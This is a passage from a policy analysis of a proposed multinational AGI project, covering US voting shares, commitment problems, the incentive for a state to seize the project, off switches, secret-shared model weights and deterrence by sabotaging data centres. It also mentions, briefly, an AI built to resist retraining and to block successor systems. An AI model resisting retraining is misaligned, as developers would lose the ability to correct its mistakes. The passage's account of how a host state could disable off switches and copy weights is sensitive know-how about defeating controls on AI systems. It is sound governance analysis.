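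The organisation could close the gap with a small change to the draft, by requiring 66.7 of the full 100 points however many carried votes. If the 23 points for later buyers carried no votes, the United States would need another 14.7 points. The countries in good standing have only 10, so the United States would have to persuade at least some of the other founders.

### Powers outside the list of major decisions

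The draft treaty's list of major decisions covers much of what a leading member should not control. It includes which company develops the AI, limits on the model specification, the deployment of a system, the release of weights, transfers of intellectual property to companies, and amendments. MacAskill wants the limits on the specification to keep the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. But the United States could decide anything those limits left open if the members treated the details as routine.

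The list of major decisions does not mention starting a training run or naming a director. The members could add both, because the list covers only what major decisions "include". Unless they added training runs, the United States could use its 52% of the votes to start a run that every other member thought reckless, provided the run complied with a separate safety policy. That policy, which also needs two thirds of the votes, might restrict training runs. The United States might also determine which unlisted decisions were major, because the draft has no rule for who does.

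The rules on exemptions leave a less obvious gap. Members may train a model outside the project with more than 10²⁷ operations if the organisation approves and can check that the model will not be able to automate much AI research. Approving such a run isn't on the list either, so the American government could approve runs by its own companies and refuse everyone else's. It might also be able to move the threshold, which the draft leaves to the organisation. If so, frontier development could continue outside the project in the United States, even though the monopoly is meant to end it.

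The draft lists enforcement as a major decision, which makes the problem of punishment worse because the United States can block any decision that needs two thirds of the votes, including a penalty for its own violations. If the rules barred it from voting in its own case, the others would have 48 points and would need 32 of them. The countries outside the founding group could have 33, enough to punish the United States even if all eight of its allies objected. American negotiators would surely reject that. They might accept it if six of the eight other founders also had to agree, since those countries depend on the United States for much of their security and would not punish it lightly.

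### Is 52% too much or too little?

MacAskill defends the American majority as a way not only to get the United States to join, but also to make decisions quickly, which could matter if AI started to improve very fast. He considers the small group of founders unjust to most of the world's people, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep a single country from making every decision.

The other countries could offer to share the cost, contribute researchers and guarantee supplies of chips and chip-making machines. They could also threaten to withhold those supplies, close their markets or start a rival project. MacAskill argues that such threats need not be very believable, because the plan asks the United States to give up so little. He suggests that a few democracies form a coalition before they approach Washington, so that they can bargain together.

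How much the United States would want other countries' help depends on what its leaders expect from AI. If they expect it to resemble electricity or the internet, they may mainly want to share the cost. MacAskill thinks the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, far above the projection that Abecassis and colleagues use for 2028. At that price, the American share would be $520 billion, and the other founders would pay $150 billion. If American leaders expect a sudden leap to superintelligence, the money will matter less. But other countries would then have reason to fear losing all their power, and might make threats that seem absurd today.

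One argument that 52% is too much is that the United States could keep every veto with far less. Under a two-thirds rule, any member with slightly more than a third of the votes can block a major decision. A 34% share would therefore let the United States block changes to the AI's aims, the release of weights or an amendment. The other 18 points only allow it to run the project without any other member's support.

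Making the arrangement temporary offers little reassurance. MacAskill wants the members to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years after AGI, the other members might be negotiating with a leading member that no longer needs their money, researchers or chips.

The same terms could seem inadequate to Washington. Four countries with a small fraction of the votes could stop the United States from deploying a system it had paid more for than anyone else. American companies would have to end their own frontier training, and half of the project's computers would be abroad. A president who thought American companies could build AGI without help might see no reason to accept these terms, even though China would find them too generous to the United States.

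A government can defend its interests with a veto, so the argument for giving it a majority of the votes depends mostly on speed. The founders could test how much the United States values that speed by offering it 45% of the votes and giving the other 7 points to non-founding countries. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need just over 5 more points to pass a routine decision, or about the combined votes of three average founders. If it could not persuade three of its eight closest partners, the decision would probably deserve more discussion.

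## Whether agreed limits would bind the leading member

A smaller share of the votes would restrain the United States only if it obeyed the votes it lost. While the organisation was new and had built nothing very valuable, the United States would gain little by disobeying. That could change once the organisation had the most powerful AI in the world, but the other members would have to decide whether to join long before then.

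### Why a sincere promise can fail

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why governments fight. War destroys part of what they are fighting over, so some peaceful division would leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that they may be unable to trust each other to keep to that division, even if each knows exactly what the other wants and how strong it is. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise fails when everyone can see in advance that whoever made it will later do better by breaking it.

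Suppose two states have 100 units to divide this year and 100 next year. A war destroys a tenth of what is left to divide, and the winner takes the rest. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning this year and a 90% chance next year. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 70% of the remaining 180, or 126. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most 100 this year. Next year the rising state could expect 81 from a war, so it will leave the declining state no more than 19. Waiting is worth at most 119, so the declining state attacks now.

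Both states would have preferred to divide the 200 peacefully, with 130 for the declining state and 70 for the rising one. The rising state can expect only 54 from a war now. But that deal requires it to hand over 30 next year, when it could get away with handing over only 19.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that bargaining breaks down in this way when the shift in power is larger than the amount peace saves. In the example, the rising state's expected payoff from war grows by 27, from 54 to 81, while peace saves only 20. If its chance of winning rose to 80% instead of 90%, the increase would be 18 and the two states could stay at peace.

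Even if it does not expect an attack, the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival is stronger, Fearon writes. Before 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans in return for peace, but Fearon thinks the promise was not worth proposing because it would have been so plainly unenforceable.

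### How success makes the organisation worth seizing

In a joint AI developer, the other members lose power relative to the leading member over time. At the start, the leading member needs their money, researchers and chips. As they hand these over, they lose the leverage to object, while control of the organisation becomes more valuable.

Suppose the leading member receives 40% of the organisation's value as long as it keeps the agreement. If it tries to seize the organisation, it has a 50% chance of getting 90% of the value and a 50% chance of getting nothing. Whether or not the attempt succeeds, it also suffers sanctions and lost trust equivalent to 60% of the value.

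| Stage | Value of the organisation | Leader's return from keeping the agreement | Leader's return from trying to seize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | 100 | 40 | −15 |
| Early AGI | 400 | 160 | 120 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 | 800 | 840 |

Seizure benefits the leader once the value passes 1,200, so success in building AI is enough to undo the bargain even if the rules and the leader's motives don't change.

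A fixed penalty is a poor safeguard because the organisation could become valuable enough to make seizing it worth the penalty. To prevent seizure, the penalty would have to be more than 100 if the organisation were worth 2,000, and more than 500 if it were worth 10,000. But if the other members could cut the leader's chance of success below about 44%, the leader would not gain from seizure at any value. Giving the leader 45% of the benefits instead of 40% would have the same effect.

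*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and explains why the penalty for breaking such a commitment might shrink. A financial penalty that seems enormous today could be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed. A public promise puts the government's reputation at risk, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to foreigners if doing so seemed to benefit the country.

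Fear of retaliation may not bind the leading member either. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each also like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to meet again does not restrain them, because whoever is shot cannot retaliate.

Patell and Guest add that a government's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. An AI monopoly that lasted 20 years would span several American administrations, so the other members would be trusting presidents who had not yet been elected.

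The problem is more serious if advanced AI would put one country beyond outside pressure. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance of that above 50% if a single country develops superintelligence. Patell and Guest are less sure, partly because the country would also have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. They argue that a rival needs less persuading not to start a war if it doubts that such dominance is possible or that the United States would abuse it. But joining a monopoly requires more trust than staying at peace, because members also have to close their own AI programmes.

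Frendem, Joseph and Spaniel (2025) point out in *Explaining peace during long and rapid power shifts* that rapid shifts in power often pass without war. They attribute this to "grand bargains" that the declining side backs with a threat. The other members of an AI monopoly would therefore need a threat that still worked when the leader was at its strongest.

### Scattered data centres, off switches and divided weights

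Forethought's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" would place half of the data centres outside the United States and give the leaders of all nine founding members access to off switches. If technically feasible, the organisation would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed. Forethought intends the switches and the encryption to guard against the US government taking over the data centres after AGI exists.

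Fearon observed that a rising state can gain by giving away some sources of its strength, because other states then have less reason to attack it. Building data centres abroad has this effect if they can work without the ones in the United States and their host governments would refuse an American demand to hand them over. Several of the other founding members have American troops on their soil, so they might not refuse.

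If the eight shared their half equally, each would have about 6% of the total, so they would have to combine their computers to match what the United States had seized. A training run that took six months on all the machines would take either side about a year. The eight would still be far better off than with the single facility that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, which its host could seize all at once.

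A remote off switch works only if the command reaches the machines. A host government with soldiers and engineers in the building could cut the connection or remove the device before the other members noticed. Chips with expiring permissions, like those in the previous section, would eventually shut down if the host cut the connection. To keep using them, the host would have to alter them, which might take months, but it would have physical possession and plenty of time. A switch also wouldn't disable a copy of the weights that somebody had already moved elsewhere.

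The United States might also refuse to allow the switches. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes in a note that the country plausibly "wouldn't stand for this", and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership followed investment, the United States would keep slightly more than half of the chips whatever the others destroyed. The others would also lose their own means of catching up, so an American government might doubt that they would destroy their chips.

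**Divided weights.** Forethought suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method of splitting a secret number such as an encryption key. In a simple version, the key is 7 and three governments each receive one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16), which lie on the line y = 7 + 3x. Any two governments can draw the line and find that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One government alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through its point could cross the axis anywhere. To require six governments, the designers would use a curve that takes six points to determine.

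Encryption protects the stored weights well, but the computers have to decrypt them to run the AI. A host that seized a data centre while the system was running might be able to copy the weights, unless the chips kept them hidden. The host would also have many of the engineers, who would know how to train another system, and it could order those who were its citizens to do so. Foreign engineers could leave and raise the alarm, which is a good reason to have them in every building.

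The founders' rule counts governments rather than votes. American negotiators would surely notice that six of the eight other founders could therefore unlock the weights without American consent, even though the United States would have a formal veto over releasing them.

The AI itself might provide some protection. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests a model specification that forbids the AI to help the United States overthrow foreign governments and requires it to block attempts to build a successor without this safeguard. Such a system would not cooperate with a government that seized it, but a government with the weights and the right engineers might be able to retrain it. An AI that could reliably resist retraining would also be dangerous, because its developers might need to retrain it to correct a mistake.

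### Pressure from outside the laboratory

The countries that supply chips and chipmaking machines could threaten to cut off supplies if the leading member broke the agreement. This threat doesn't depend on who controls the building that houses the chips, but an embargo would work slowly. A government that seized a million chips could keep using them until they wore out or became obsolete, and by then AI might have helped it build its own factories. Washington could also retaliate by withholding the American components that the Dutch manufacturer ASML needs for its machines.

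The suppliers could make their leverage last longer by delivering chips in small batches, each conditional on a successful inspection. Powell's analysis supports this, finding that states bargaining over a source of power, such as territory, can avoid war if each concession changes the balance only slightly. A sudden jump, like the loss of a vital mountain pass, can make agreement impossible. In one version of Powell's model, if war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, war is certain only if one side's chance of winning jumps by at least 25 percentage points. Copying the weights, unlike receiving chips in batches, would give someone everything at once.

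A more drastic answer is to let many states keep their own means of stopping the organisation. Governments might already threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects, and Delaney ranks the possible steps from cyberattacks to nuclear detonations. A 2026 scheme for "multi-sovereign" deterrence would combine this threat with a joint developer that controlled most of the world's frontier computing power.

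Under this scheme, the organisation could punish a member by cutting its access to advanced models and, in grave cases, to computing power. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch off computing facilities remotely. In an extreme case, any state with the weapons to do so could attack the data centres, which the organisation would have deliberately built far from cities.

The claimed advantage is that members would not have to rely on the leader's promises or on the organisation itself. If one state captured the organisation, the others could still stop that state with tools it did not control. The leader's allies could not protect it by outvoting everyone else, and small states would have a share of real power. In the earlier example, this could reduce the leader's chance of a successful seizure to below 44%.

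States would be much less equal in their power to attack data centres than in their power to use the switches. Few could credibly threaten a data centre in Nevada or Inner Mongolia, and those that could are mostly nuclear powers with privileges of their own. Delaney points out that an attack on American soil would risk fierce retaliation, and that the United States might regard the threat as a bluff. The scheme's author replies that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, and a missile fired at the United States in peacetime would start a war. The author is also unsure whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

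It would also be hard to know when to act. AI improves gradually, so a leading member could take more control in steps that were each too small to justify an attack. It could also put its computers underground. For a contest between the United States and China, Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60% chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25%, which is low for a safeguard that is supposed to make a treaty hold.

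Off switches could make a crisis worse by rewarding whoever acts first. Suppose that in a struggle over the data centres, each side would have a 60% chance of winning if it moved first and a 40% chance if it waited. If the struggle would destroy a tenth of the value at stake, each side could expect 54% of the original value from moving first, so it would need at least that much to wait. No division can give both sides 54%. If the struggle would destroy a fifth, each side would need only 48%, and a peaceful division would be possible.

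The members could also shut the system down by accident. If any of nine governments could use the switch, and each had a 1% chance a year of using it by mistake, the chance of a mistaken shutdown would be about 9% a year and 60% over ten years. If a shutdown required two governments to make separate mistakes in the same year, the chance would be about 0.3% a year. But allies share intelligence, so one false report could mislead several of them at once. Requiring more governments to agree would prevent more accidents, but it would also give the leading member more time and mean it could block a shutdown by winning over fewer governments.

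Deterrence also conflicts with secrecy. Delaney notes that people who favour deterrence might want weaker cybersecurity, so that rivals could watch a project and disrupt it without using missiles. A joint laboratory, however, would need very strong security to prevent theft of the model weights. The members could reduce this conflict by placing their own inspectors in the laboratory, but a host government that planned a seizure could expel them.

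### Terms that end or come up for review

If the founders cannot bind the leader permanently, they could grant its privileges temporarily. Intelsat's founders did this in 1964 by requiring a later negotiation, which reduced the American vote from about 60% to at most 40%. The founders of the United Nations also provided for a review, but the great powers kept their vetoes.

The review clause is Article 109 of the UN Charter. Finkelstein's *Reviewing the United Nations Charter* explains that it came from states that feared the five great powers would dominate the organisation. If nobody had called a review conference by the General Assembly's tenth annual session, in 1955, the question had to go on that session's agenda. The Assembly then decided to hold a conference at a suitable time. The Stimson Center's *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* notes that the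 conference has never taken place, although a coalition began a new campaign for one in 2025.

The great powers cannot veto a conference to review the UN Charter. WFM-IGP's *Reviving Article 109* points out that two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call one at any time. But an amendment takes effect only if two thirds of UN members ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Council. A permanent member can therefore attend the conference and still block any amendment that would remove its veto. Sharei, who writes on UN reform, considers this ratification requirement the biggest obstacle to changing the Charter.

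Intelsat's members had a duty to negotiate, while UN members only had to consider whether to hold a conference. Neither agreement set a date for taking away the strongest members' votes, and the United States kept its majority at Intelsat until the new terms took effect. The duty to negotiate probably mattered less than the Europeans' growing bargaining power at Intelsat. The United States could also lose its majority there without endangering its security.

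The veto, by contrast, protected each permanent member from the Council's use of force, and the Cold War made that protection more valuable. During the debate over a review, the American government wanted to stop permanent members from vetoing the admission of new members, but the Soviet Union rejected even that change. Any permanent member that gave up its veto while its rivals kept theirs would have been worse off.

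In an AI monopoly, a compulsory review might let the leader demand more votes if AI had increased its advantage. Forethought's deadline for permanent terms adds to this danger because it could fall as late as five years after AGI, and the draft treaty has no rule for missing it. An expert committee may have to decide when AGI has arrived, so a leader with friends on it could delay the start of the five years.

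The founders could make the leader's privileges lapse automatically unless the other members voted to renew them, so that the leader could not keep them just by refusing to negotiate. The expiry date should fall before the organisation lets AI take over most of its research, while the leader still needs the other members' chips and money. The leader could still ignore the expiry or threaten to leave, so the clause would work best if the other members also controlled something the leader needed then, such as the next delivery of chips.

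### How much privilege weak safeguards can support

Formal privileges can make seizure easier. A majority of the votes could let the leading member replace inspectors, control over the director could give it early information, and hosting most of the computers could leave the other members with few after a seizure. Suppose safeguards reduce the leading member's chance of a successful seizure to 30%, and each of these privileges adds 6 percentage points. With two privileges the chance is 42%, still below the 44% at which seizure could become worthwhile. With all three it is 48%. If the safeguards reduce the chance only to 40%, a single privilege raises it to 46%, which is already above that threshold.

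The available safeguards all seem too weak to justify much confidence. Dispersed data centres and divided keys would probably delay a seizure rather than prevent it, and threats of attack might start a war. The founders should therefore be more cautious about granting the leader a voting majority or a large share of the computers than about granting it a veto over new training runs, because a veto would not help it seize a data centre. They could also offer the leader a larger share of the profits, which would give it more to lose by breaking the agreement.

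Even if the leading member were refused every privilege and had only one vote among many, it could still do harm, because its own chip designers, AI companies and army would give it structural power. If the refusal kept it out of the organisation altogether, there would be no inspectors in its data centres, and other countries would have no control over switching them off.
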